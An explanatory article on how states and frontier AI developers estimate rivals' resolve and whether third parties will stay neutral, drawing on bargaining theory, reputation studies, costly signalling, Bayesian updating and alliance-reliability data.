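# How states and AI developers forecast rivals' resolve and third-party neutrality in races and escalation

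## What resolve and neutrality are, and why plans depend on guesses about them

In the study of international conflict, resolve is how much loss and risk an actor will accept over a given stake before it gives way. Neutrality means that a third party stays out of a contest between others. A government that plans to threaten, attack or outbuild another has to forecast both, because these plans usually work only if the rival's friends stay out and the rival gives way before the government's own losses grow too large. Governments made such forecasts before the First World War and before the 2026 war with Iran. Frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) make them too. For instance, a developer considering a delay for safety testing has to guess whether its competitors would use the time to overtake it.

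A rival here is the state or company whose reaction a plan has to overcome or outpace. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, an account of two crisis games that the Washington think tank ran in 2023, describes a scenario in which a conflict grows in both intensity and scope. The fictional Purple State first strikes an airfield and a naval base in a small neighbour, Orange State. Its next attack is far heavier and extends to the satellites, radars and airfields of Orange's nuclear-armed ally, Green State.

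### Resolve, capability and intention

An actor's resolve is how much it is willing to sacrifice to get what it wants, as distinct from its capability, which is what it is able to do. A state with the larger navy may still be reluctant to lose ships over a distant reef. In *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816-1976*, Maoz (1983) compared resolve and capability as explanations for why the side that starts a dispute wins disproportionately often. In his capability model the stronger side wins, and in his resolve model the more motivated side does. Counting ships and missiles is a good way to forecast outcomes only to the extent that the capability model is right.

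Nobody can observe resolve directly, as the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer stressed in the talk behind NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019). Analysts are therefore tempted to infer that a side was resolved because it held out, then use that resolve to explain why it held out. *Resolve in international politics* (Kertzer 2019), the slides for the talk, describes how to avoid this circular reasoning by measuring the situation and the actor's dispositions independently of the outcome. Kertzer drew on experiments on American public opinion and records of great-power interventions between 1946 and 2003, and concluded that resolve comes from the two in combination and that dispositions matter especially. Two governments with the same stakes may therefore back down at different points.

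Scholars do not agree on a definition of resolve. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, defines it broadly as willingness to stand firm in a particular dispute. The paper also lists narrower definitions: the greatest risk of a breakdown in bargaining that a party will accept, a general taste for risk, and a readiness to endure losses. The definition at the start ties resolve to a given stake, which guards against treating it as a fixed quantity that a country carries from one dispute to the next.

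It also helps to ask what an actor has the resolve to *do*. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, an atoll in the South China Sea. China kept its navy conspicuously away, stepped up economic and political pressure, refused to back down, and took control of the shoal after three months. An analyst who asked only whether China would open fire would not have foreseen how the dispute ended. Restraint also doesn't show that an actor is close to giving way. Kenkel and Schram (2024) modelled nuclear crises and found that in a pure contest of nerves, the more resolved side runs greater risks of escalation and does better. But when resolve also affects a state's willingness to compete at lower levels, the more resolved side may choose the less risky or less decisive measure.

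Intention, what an actor plans to do, needs a separate estimate because a rival can fully believe a threat and still resist. Cebul and colleagues argue that a coercive demand needs both a credible threat to punish defiance and an equally credible assurance of restraint if the target complies. A target gains nothing by yielding if it expects an attack or further demands either way. They cite the argument that when American forces crossed the 38th parallel in Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that the United States had aggressive aims and dismissed its later promises of restraint. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about Saddam Hussein, who expected the United States to act against him and chose to resist anyway.

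Cebul and colleagues also tested the idea by surveying American citizens about a hypothetical dispute in which China makes the demands. When China was described as more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. Because the respondents were not leaders under pressure, the historical cases are at least as important as evidence. A challenger may therefore underestimate a rival's resolve because it misjudges how its own intentions look to the rival. It may think that only one province is at stake while the rival thinks its survival is.

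### Neutrality comes in degrees

A third party is any actor outside the contest whose help, refusal or entry could change the outcome. In a war, a third state may refuse both sides the use of its bases, keep trading with both, supply arms to one, join sanctions against the other, or fight. These steps run roughly from least to most involved, though states can skip some or take them out of order. A forecast that a country "will stay neutral" is incomplete unless it specifies the step at which the country will stop.

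An ally's neutrality can also hurt a challenger, for example when the challenger's aircraft need that ally's runways. So the planner has to forecast both whether the rival's friends will do little and whether the challenger's own friends will do enough.

In an AI race between states, the third parties include the countries whose firms make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, the countries that host large data centres, and allies that may or may not copy one side's export controls. Most of these are unlikely to intervene militarily, so the practical questions are who sells to whom and who joins a ban. In a race between companies, the third parties are governments, suppliers of chips and computing power, investors, large customers, and smaller developers that might try to take a leader's place if it slowed down. Regulation that binds every competitor affects such a race very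 differently from regulation that binds a single firm.

Who counts as a third party depends on how the contest is defined. In the CSIS scenario, Purple has a dispute with Orange over maritime territory, and Green is Orange's treaty ally. When Purple plans its first strike, it forecasts whether Green will stay neutral. Once Green responds, Purple needs to forecast Green's resolve.

Beliefs about third parties also affect the resolve of the main parties. Cebul and colleagues point to a study of Germany's decision to renew submarine warfare against American vessels in early 1917. German leaders believed that the United States would almost certainly enter the war, and a government that thinks a third party's neutrality is already lost has little reason to make sacrifices to keep it. They also mention some evidence that Saddam Hussein made the opposite error, expecting other powers to restrain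 the United States, which made resistance look less risky than it was.

### Why asking the rival does not settle the matter

Plans depend heavily on the rival's breaking point, but planners can't learn it simply by asking. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard explanation of why. It starts from the puzzle that two rational states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, because war is costly.

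He gives the example of two sides bargaining over $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and the two sides' costs of war relative to the stakes are c(A) and c(B), both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c(A) and p + c(B). The notation also separates capability, which is measured by p, from resolve, which is reflected in c. A state that cares more about the issue has a lower c, because its costs are smaller relative to what it might win.

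A does not know c(B), so it may demand too much. If A demands $70, a B with costs of $20 would just accept the remaining $30. But if B's cost is really $10, fighting is worth $40 to B, so it rejects the offer and war follows. Fearon shows that under broad conditions, an uncertain A that does not fear the costs of war too much does best with a demand that carries some chance of war, because a larger demand also brings a larger gain if B accepts.

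B could announce beforehand what it would fight for. But if A demanded less after a stern announcement, B would make one even if it would never fight, so A would learn nothing from it. States can also have reason to hide their strength to protect a planned first strike, or to hide their willingness to fight so that they don't look like the aggressor. War by miscalculation therefore requires both private information and a reason to misstate it.

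Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Britain was the most important third party. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, avoided pointed questions about what Britain would do in a war, because asking them might have revealed how strongly Germany was backing Austria. As a result, the British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing off had become much harder. Fearon counts third states' intentions as part of what governments know privately, so his argument covers neutrality as well as resolve.

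Costly signals, acts that an irresolute actor would be unwilling to imitate, can convey information when words do not, but they may also raise the risk of war. Observers can also interpret the same act in opposite ways. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea and simulated a blockade. Chubb and colleagues note that many foreigners took this response as proof of China's resolve to use force, while others took it as proof that China would not carry out its threats.

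However, talk is not always worthless. Fearon's result assumes that an announcement does not affect either side's payoffs. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) points out that making a threat is dangerous because it changes how other states see the threatening state's intentions. States know this and threaten anyway when they are resolved enough, so even a private threat can convey some information. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that what they leave unexplained in any single case is close to a coin toss. A planner can therefore assign a probability to the rival yielding, but cannot make it certain by diplomacy alone.

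### The break-even probability

How good does that probability have to be? Take an invented challenger that gains 10 if its rival yields, loses 30 if the rival resists, and gets 0 if it does nothing. Write p now for the chance that the rival yields. The challenge is worth, on average,

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30.

This is above zero only when p is greater than 30/(10 + 30) = 0.75, so a challenger that could lose three times what it could win must be right more than 75% of the time to gain on average. In general, this break-even probability is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

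Near the break-even point, a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision. At an estimate of 0.8, the challenge is worth 8 − 6 = +2 and the challenger should go ahead, but at 0.7 it is worth 7 − 9 = −2 and the challenger should not. Both estimates fit the sentence "the rival will probably yield," and few analysts could defend choosing one over the other when the rival is doing its best to mislead them.

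The payoffs are guesses too, and the loss of 30 already depends on a forecast of neutrality. A mistake in that forecast can undermine the plan in two ways. If a third party arms the rival, the challenger loses more if the rival resists, which raises the break-even probability. The help also makes the rival less likely to yield, which lowers p.

A single outcome, good or bad, does not prove whether an estimate was right. If the true chance of yielding is 0.8, the rival still resists one time in five, and the challenger then loses 30 even though its decision was sound given the odds and payoffs.

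### How a race differs from a crisis

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it expects the other to, and safety often suffers. The running example fits a crisis better than it fits a race. A crisis usually involves a demand and some sort of deadline, and afterwards everyone can see whether the troops left. A company in an AI race may postpone one release, enlarge its safety team and start a bigger training run in the same month, which makes it hard to say whether it has yielded. Before anyone can estimate p, they have to say what would count as slowing, by what date, and whether the other side could see it.

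The specialists' essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) share no definition of a race. Several describe a competition towards some undefined weapon that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible. AGI is roughly an AI system at or above human level across a general range of tasks.

Doing nothing is also rarely worth 0 in a race, because the rival moves ahead in the meantime. If the gain is still 10 and the loss 30, but doing nothing would mean a loss of 10 for the challenger, speeding up is the better choice whenever 40p − 30 is greater than −10, or p is above 0.5. If doing nothing would mean a loss of 30, the break-even probability falls to zero, and any chance that the rival gives up is reason enough to accelerate. Much of the pressure in a race comes from the assumed loss from holding back, which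 depends on a belief about what the rival will do if one slows down.

The belief that a rival will never slow down can be self-fulfilling. One side acts on it and accelerates, and the rival draws the same conclusion about the first side and accelerates too. Both forecasts now look correct, but neither side has learned how the other would have responded to restraint. A challenger in a crisis that is too confident its rival will yield discovers the mistake when the rival resists, but a side in a race that is too pessimistic about its rival has no similar way to find out, because it never tries slowing down.

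Kreps and colleagues disagree about where this leads. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already drives companies to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities is more dangerous, and that a faster, more transparent race might steady their expectations. Her argument depends on racing states being transparent, and Fearon's argument gives a reason to doubt that they would be. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, true or not, so fear of a rival's breakthrough could alone prompt a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger later.

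*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's arguments to raise a similar worry. It applies his private-information argument to the period before one state builds AI far beyond human ability, but puts more weight on his other explanation of war, the commitment problem. Two sides may fail to settle because one of them could not be trusted to keep the bargain later. A state about to gain a decisive lead can promise restraint, but its rival must decide whether to believe the promise while it can still attack.

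## How to estimate a rival's resolve

The running example depends on the chance that the rival yields. An analyst can estimate it from five kinds of evidence: what the rival has at stake now, what losses it can bear, who leads it and what those leaders face at home, how it behaved in earlier disputes, and what signals it is sending. It makes sense to consider them roughly in that order. A rival can do little to disguise its geography or its dependence on imported oil, but it chooses its signals knowing that others are watching, so they are the easiest evidence to fake. The analyst can form a starting estimate from the slower-moving evidence, then raise or lower it based on the signals.

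### What the rival has at stake

In Fearon's example, a side that has an even chance of winning a war, values the prize at 100 and expects fighting to cost it 20 would accept any settlement above 30% of the prize. If it valued the prize at 400, it would hold out for 45% with the same army, because the war would cost only a twentieth of what the prize was worth to it.

A rival's resolve depends on how much the rival itself values the stakes, which may include things the challenger's demand doesn't mention, such as the further demands the rival expects if it complies, or its leader's hold on office. Evidence from before the crisis is especially useful because the rival then had less reason to misrepresent how much it cared. An analyst can look at what the rival had spent on holding the disputed territory and which settlements it had turned down.

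Argentina misjudged Britain's resolve over the Falkland Islands. It had tried for decades to recover the islands from Britain, and its military government invaded in 1982, confident that Britain did not value them enough to fight. Yet Britain had refused throughout those decades to force a transfer on the islanders, which was some evidence of what it would not give up. After the invasion, Britain also had to decide whether to let another state take its territory by force, a separate question from what the islands were worth.

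Some statistical evidence supports putting stakes first. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) cites Danilovic's work on extended deterrence, which means discouraging an attack on someone else, usually an ally. She found that a defender's interests in the dispute predicted success better than its reputation did.

### What costs it can bear

Power affects resolve by making it easier to resist. A large economy can absorb sanctions that would ruin a small one, and a government with full grain stores can wait out a blockade. But a state that can endure hardship may still be unwilling to, so the analyst has to assess both its ability and its willingness.

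In 2018 RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for estimating resolve, which it called "will to fight". *National Will to Fight*, by McNerney and colleagues, defines this as a government's determination to keep up military operations even as its chances of success fall or the sacrifices grow. It draws on a literature review, interviews and 15 case studies, and proposes 15 political, economic and military variables for analysts to assess, including national identity, economic resilience, popular support and relations between the government and the armed forces. A companion study by Connable and colleagues offers a similar method for military units, since an army may not fight even if its government is determined to.

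The analyst goes through the variables for a particular conflict and judges whether each one strengthens or weakens the rival's determination, and why. This makes it harder for one vivid fact, such as an unpopular president, to decide the whole estimate. It also draws the analyst's attention to duration, because a government might tolerate a week of air strikes but not a year of rationing. McNerney and colleagues called their model exploratory, and it does not produce a probability, so the analyst still has to decide how much each variable matters and turn the result into a number.

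### Who decides, and what they face at home

Kertzer's work suggests that leaders differ in disposition, so it matters who actually makes the decision, what those people would personally lose by retreating, and whether anyone at home could overrule or replace them.

A leader's decisions at home can help forecasters predict how that leader will behave abroad. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that these decisions may shape foreign expectations, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. One of their examples is Ronald Reagan, whose conduct at home impressed Soviet officials. Domestic evidence should be most useful for a new leader with no record in international crises. However, a leader who defeats a trade union has shown that they will accept one kind of political damage, and they may be less willing to accept casualties.

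The type of government is a less reliable guide. One well-known theory holds that democracies make more credible threats because voters will punish a leader who threatens in public and then retreats. But an autocrat may also fear punishment from generals or a nationalist public, though control of the press may make it easier to retreat quietly. Chubb and colleagues note that China's political environment is both highly nationalistic and increasingly authoritarian, which could affect its resolve in many different ways.

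### Whether past conduct is a guide

President Truman defended the American intervention in Korea by warning that inaction would encourage more attacks in other countries. Thomas Schelling, an economist and leading theorist of deterrence, made the classic version of this argument, saying that if the United States did not answer Soviet probes around the world, bolder ones would follow elsewhere. In the strongest version of the theory, how a state acts in a territorial dispute in Asia affects what a different rival expects it to do in Europe.

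Several scholars have searched the historical record for evidence that states judge a rival's resolve by its past behaviour, and found little. Hopf reported that Soviet leaders did not treat American behaviour in peripheral regions as a guide to what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Press studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War, and found no evidence that they predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. In his account, they judged credibility by the opponent's current power and interests. Mercer offered a psychological explanation. He argued that observers attribute an adversary's backing down to circumstances but its standing firm to character, so it can acquire a reputation for firmness but not for weakness.

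Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo objected that Press's contrast between reputation and interests is misleading, because states learn about each other's interests partly from past actions. An official who says "they don't care enough about that island to fight" may have concluded this from an earlier retreat without mentioning it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also argued that leaders in a crisis concentrate on new information, such as mobilisations and messages, and have already absorbed what they learned from the past. The effect of a reputation should therefore be easiest to see earlier, in decisions about whether to start a dispute at all.

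The Falklands case fits both objections. Costa Méndez, the Argentine foreign minister, cited Suez in 1956 and Rhodesia as evidence that Britain would negotiate over colonial questions and not use force. The Argentines discussed these precedents before they invaded. A historian who read only the records of the crisis that followed would find the Argentines repeating that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but would not find where they got that idea.

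To test the argument, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a dataset of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. They gave a country a bad mark if it had yielded without using force and a good mark if it had used force and won. Stalemates, compromises and lost wars earned neither, because they are ambiguous evidence of resolve. Egypt, for example, lost the 1973 war against Israel but showed great resolve by choosing to fight from a position of weakness. Each mark counted in full the following year and faded to nothing over ten years. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then looked at whether another state started a dispute with the country. They excluded disputes that the country started itself, since a government may pick a fight to repair its image.

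A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Some of this difference arose because states involved in many disputes have more occasions to yield and also attract more challenges. After Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for this, a country that had recently yielded was still more than twice as likely to be challenged. Victory had the opposite effect. A country that had not won a fight in ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

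Leaving out the state that had won the concession reduced the increase in the risk of a challenge from above 100% to about 60%, so other states drew lessons too, but weaker ones. Replacing the leader who had yielded made no detectable difference. A country that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while backing down over something else had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. All of these increases are relative to a low baseline risk, since most pairs of states go most years without a dispute.

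Sceptics still have a point about the strongest claims about reputation. One of them, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, accepted that past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. The statistics are compatible with this, because the measured effect weakens as the disputes become less alike.

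The statistics show that challengers act as if past retreats matter, but not that they are right to do so. Argentina inferred from Britain's past retreats that Britain would not fight, as the theory predicts, but Britain sent a task force. A retreat can even make a government firmer the next time. Clare and Danilovic found that among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, the Ford administration responded aggressively, partly to show resolve after Vietnam. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* adds that one side's resolve depends on what it believes about the other's. If a state comes to think that its opponent is more resolved, it may become less willing to stand firm, which may embolden the opponent.

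A rival's past conduct should shift the estimate substantially if the earlier dispute was recent, concerned the same kind of issue and ended clearly, but only a little otherwise. Whether Iran's conduct in 2025 was a fair guide to 2026 depends on how alike the two situations were. If an analyst has already used an earlier retreat to infer that the stakes are low, counting it again as evidence about reputation exaggerates its importance.

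### How observers judge resolve in practice

Experiments show which of these kinds of evidence people use to judge resolve. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2019), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo asked American respondents to judge the resolve of two unnamed countries in a crisis. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a description at random to separate the influence of each. The features included the countries' capabilities, stakes, past behaviour and signals. Respondents relied heavily on these four, so the researchers called ordinary citizens "intuitive deterrence theorists". Respondents also saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, the reverse of what the theory about voters predicts. In a follow-up, a group of elite decision makers agreed with the public about democracies and read costly signals in much the same way.

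Scenarios about unnamed countries leave out old grudges. Chubb and colleagues asked 13,051 people in 11 Indo-Pacific countries about a scenario involving China. Chinese government ships collide with those of the respondent's country in disputed waters or, for India and Kazakhstan, patrols clash on the land border. People die on both sides, and China demands the arrest of that country's commander and privately threatens economic punishment and force. On average, respondents put the chance that China would use force at 64.2% and the chance that it would eventually back down at 47.4%.

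Respondents who saw China as militarily strong put the chance that it would use force at 65.5%, against 59.8% among the rest. The difference was similar between people with cold feelings towards China, who put it at 68.1%, and people with warm feelings, who put it at 61.3%. These two groups differed more on the chance that China would back down, which the cold group put at 41.1% and the warm group at 55.1%. Respondents in countries against which China had used force did not give higher estimates of its military resolve. That is weak evidence against the idea that using force gives a state a reputation for resolve, because China had used force against only three of the 11 countries, and those three differ from the others in many ways.

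These surveys measure beliefs, which nobody can check against what China would really have done, but they suggest ways to examine an estimate. The average estimates for force and for backing down add up to more than 100%. This is possible if a state uses force and then gives up, but an analyst who finds it in a team's answers should ask whether the members meant that. A team could also ask members who like the rival and members who dislike it for separate estimates, then compare them. Committee estimates need particular care because Chubb and colleagues cite an experiment by Wayne and colleagues in which groups tended to rate an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did.

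People in government also attend to different evidence depending on their job. *Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo, 2014) showed this by studying how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied on vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and on evidence that fit their existing theories. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they were organised to count. The book is about judging intentions, but the lesson also applies to resolve. A president who has met a rival leader and an agency that has counted the rival's missiles may disagree because they have examined different evidence. It helps if both write down what they relied on before they argue about the conclusion.

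### Signals and how they fail

A signal is evidence of resolve only if a resolute rival is more likely to send it than an irresolute one. This difference usually arises because the signal is costly. Fearon described two ways a signal can be costly, and Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extended the list to four by classifying costs by when they are incurred and whether they depend on what the signaller does later.

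| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the signaller pays only if it backs down | A president publicly vows to defend an ally |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a military base in the ally's country |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Running that base year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the signaller recovers part by carrying out the threat | Building bomb shelters for civilians |

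A public vow makes it harder for a leader to back down because voters, allies or generals may punish a retreat. It fails if nobody would punish the leader, or if the punishment would be mild compared with the harm of fighting. An analyst therefore needs to know who would punish this particular leader, and how. A vow can also make a bluffing leader willing to fight, because backing down may now be worse for the leader than fighting.

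A sunk cost is gone whatever happens next, so it doesn't make fighting more attractive later. It is evidence of resolve only if an irresolute rival would not have paid it. A rich state, for example, can afford an impressive parade without being ready for war. The signal also fails if a bluffer has as much to gain as a sincere actor. This is the main reason Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider sunk costs a poor way for the United States to show that it would not exploit a decisive lead in AI.

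Installment costs can be large. Quek estimates that keeping nuclear weapons at one NATO base costs about $260 million a year, assuming the cost of the American arsenal is spread evenly over its warheads. The weapons there would hardly change the outcome of a nuclear war, but continuing to pay for them and risk accidents can signal commitment. However, a government may stop paying, so an observer has to guess whether the next parliament will renew the money. Unless closing the base would cost more than keeping it open, the signaller may need something else, such as a treaty, to make the future payments believable.

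Patell and Guest describe bomb shelters, Quek's example of a reducible cost. A state pays for shelters now, and they save some of its people's lives if it goes to war. This makes carrying out a threat of war relatively less harmful to the state. But a state that would never start a war also has reason to build shelters if it fears an attack. Building them may therefore show fear of war as much as willingness to fight one. Shelters also fail as a signal of resolve if they would save too few lives to affect the state's decision to go to war.

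Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments on how people perceive credibility. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when they were high. Reducible costs made it more credible even when they were low.

Real signals usually combine several kinds. Moving troops to a border costs money immediately and for as long as they stay. It also improves the state's chances of winning and, unless the move was secret, exposes the government to embarrassment if it brings them home. Quek notes that mobilisation is the standard example of a sunk cost even though it is clearly a mixed case. An analyst who considers only the money spent on a mobilisation will miss its other effects.

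### Working out how far a signal should move the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a signal should change the challenger's estimate of its rival's resolve. Suppose the challenger gains 10 if the rival yields and loses 30 if the rival resists. For simplicity, suppose also that a resolute rival always resists and an irresolute one always yields. If the challenger initially puts the chance that the rival is resolute at 0.2, the chance of yielding is 0.8, and the expected value of a challenge is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2.

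The rival then mobilises. Suppose that 80% of resolute rivals would mobilise in this situation and only 20% of irresolute ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 are resolute and 16 of them mobilise. The other 80 are irresolute and 16 of them mobilise as well. Half of the rivals that mobilise are therefore resolute:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

If the rival has a 50% chance of yielding, the challenge has an expected value of 40 × 0.5 − 30 = −10, so the challenger should call it off.

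If the rival had only issued a stern statement, the evidence would be weaker. Suppose 80% of resolute rivals and 70% of irresolute ones would issue one. Out of the same 100 rivals, 16 resolute and 56 irresolute ones would do so, so the chance that the rival is resolute rises only to 16/72, or about 0.22, and the challenge is still worth about +1.1. Resolute rivals are just as likely to issue the statement as to mobilise, but the statement is weaker evidence because so many irresolute rivals issue it too. An analyst who considers only whether a resolute rival would act this way will treat the two signals alike.

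The decision changes once the estimated chance that the rival is resolute passes 0.25. Starting from 0.2, this takes evidence that is more than a third more likely to come from a resolute rival than from an irresolute one. The mobilisation is four times as likely to come from a resolute rival, so it is enough on its own. The statement is only about 1.14 times as likely, so it is not. Two such statements, if independent, would raise the estimate to just under 0.25, and three would raise it to 0.27, which is enough to change the decision. Statements from three ministers reading from the same script are not independent and should be counted as one.

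The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the rival hasn't mobilised, the chance that it is resolute falls to 4/68, or about 0.06, and the value of the challenge rises to about +7.6. This holds only if the rival could have mobilised by now and the challenger would have seen it.

The figures of 80% and 20% are guesses too, so it helps to check how wrong they could be before the decision changes. If 40% of irresolute rivals would mobilise, the chance that a rival who mobilises is resolute is one in three, and the challenge is worth about −3.3. If 60% would, the chance is one in four and the challenge is worth exactly 0. An analyst who is unsure whether the right figure is 20% or 40% doesn't need to settle the question, because the advice is the same. Past crises can help to set such figures, as long as the analyst includes cases in which a state mobilised and then gave way, which are easy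 to forget because no war followed.

The calculation also assumes that mobilising is evidence of a rival's resolve but does not change it. Mobilising can strengthen a rival's position or make retreat humiliating. Some of the 16 irresolute rivals that mobilised would then resist, raising the chance of resistance above 0.5. The loss of 30 may also be too low, because a mobilised opponent can do more damage.

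## How to estimate whether third parties will stay out

The loss of 30 in the running example assumes that the rival resists alone. An analyst can estimate how likely others are to help the rival by asking what each third party has promised, what it would lose by getting involved or by staying out, whether it could act in time, and which side it expects to win.

### Four questions to ask of each third party

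Treaties are the natural place to start, but they often oblige their members to do less than the word "alliance" suggests. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization bound the United States to defend other members only against communist aggression, so it created no duty to help Pakistan against India in 1971. However, Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, notes that a separate 1959 agreement did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence, so an analyst who read only the better-known treaty would have misjudged the American commitment. Almost all American bilateral defence treaties require each party only to "act to meet the common danger" under its own constitutional processes, and leave open how, when and on what scale. Long, in *A Winning Proposition?*, argues that a state's decision to honour an alliance also depends on what has changed since it signed.

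Helping one side in a conflict may expose a third party to bombing, lost trade or a revolt at home, but staying out may lose it an ally or leave it beside a stronger and more hostile neighbour. In the Second World War the Swedish public and its leaders favoured the Allies, but Germany could punish Sweden at once and the Allies could not protect it, so Sweden stayed neutral. *Improving Conflict-Phase Access* (Frederick, Gunness and colleagues, 2023), a RAND report, collects this and many similar cases, including Turkey before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States offered Turkey large economic incentives for access to its territory, but these did not outweigh Turkish fears that the war would produce a Kurdish state.

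A government's sympathies are a poor guide to what it will do. Japan may grow more worried about China without adopting Washington's strategy towards it, according to a study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). Nieman and Gibler found that shared values and democracy do not explain which alliances are reliable.

A third party may be willing to help but too slow to affect the outcome. When Romania entered the First World War on the side of the Entente (the alliance led by Britain, France and Russia), geography and the needs of other fronts prevented its allies from delivering the support they had promised. The analyst should compare the time a third party needs to pass a law, mobilise or ship weapons with the time the contest is likely to last. For example, a parliament that needs six weeks to vote cannot stop a plan that succeeds in three days. But a challenger who relies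 on such delays is betting that the fighting will be short, and the third party can still impose sanctions afterwards.

Expectations about who will win can draw a third party into a war or keep it out. Turkey signed an alliance with Britain and France in 1939 and abandoned it after France fell in 1940. In the First World War, by contrast, Britain first hoped to contribute as little as possible while France did most of the fighting, and committed its full resources only when France seemed close to exhaustion. A third party's response depends partly on how well it can tolerate the defeat of the side it prefers. If that defeat would be a disaster for the third party, the challenger's early victories may bring it into the war.

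### Estimating each form of involvement separately

A single probability that a country will "join" is hard to use, because governments often agree to one kind of help and refuse another. Saudi Arabia gave the United States almost unrestricted use of its territory against Iraq in 1991, when it too felt threatened. In 2003 it saw little threat from Iraq and did not let American forces invade from its soil. Sweden stayed neutral but privately helped the Allies and sold them materials at a discount.

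Close allies can also refuse access. In 1973 all but one of the NATO allies refused to let the United States use their bases to supply Israel, and in 2026 Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that NATO would be a "one-way street" if the United States could not use its bases, as RealClearWire's *The Allies Who Get It* (2026) reports. A host may also withdraw access it has already given, as Thailand did when it expelled American forces after the United States used Thai bases without permission during the *Mayaguez* crisis.

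For each third party, the analyst can estimate separate probabilities for sanctions, arms supplies, bases and fighting, and the loss each would add. These forms of involvement are linked, because lending a base can lead to war. Frederick and colleagues point out that states have sometimes treated a host country as a member of the enemy coalition even when its own forces were not fighting. The most damaging form of involvement depends on the contest. In an AI race, if a country in the chip supply chain refused to sell, that could matter more than its army.

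### How often allies have kept their promises in war

Historical rates are a starting point for estimating whether a third party will fight, which is the most serious form of help. Early statistical studies suggested that allies join a state in war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this figure misleading because it ignored what the allies had promised. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many do not require the members to fight. Leeds and colleagues counted only obligations that a war had triggered, and found that states honoured 74.5% of them between 1816 and 1945.

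Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the same approach to 2003 and found that allies honoured only 50% of their commitments. For defence pacts, which are promises to help an ally under attack, the rate was 41%. Storm reports that their data contain 59 tests of an alliance before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on, so 41% comes to 42 honoured commitments out of 102. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95% without giving a period, but it matches 6 of the 43 later tests. If the rate does refer to those tests, allies honoured about 61% of the commitments tested before 1945 and only 14% of those tested afterwards, which would explain much of the fall from the earlier estimate.

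The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that allies have become much less trustworthy, because several features of the later data make it look worse. To count as having fought, an ally had to contribute at least 1,000 troops or suffer at least 100 battle deaths. Providing weapons, bases or warnings did not count, even if it ended the crisis. The data also include only wars between states, so they leave out the only time NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards, and some of the later alliances appear several times.

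The oddest result is for the United States, which, according to the data, did not honour a single alliance commitment between 1945 and 2003. Storm found that this result rests on only five real tests. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, when the United States had promised to defend both countries and could not have fought for one without fighting the other. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when the United States did take military measures in support of Taiwan.

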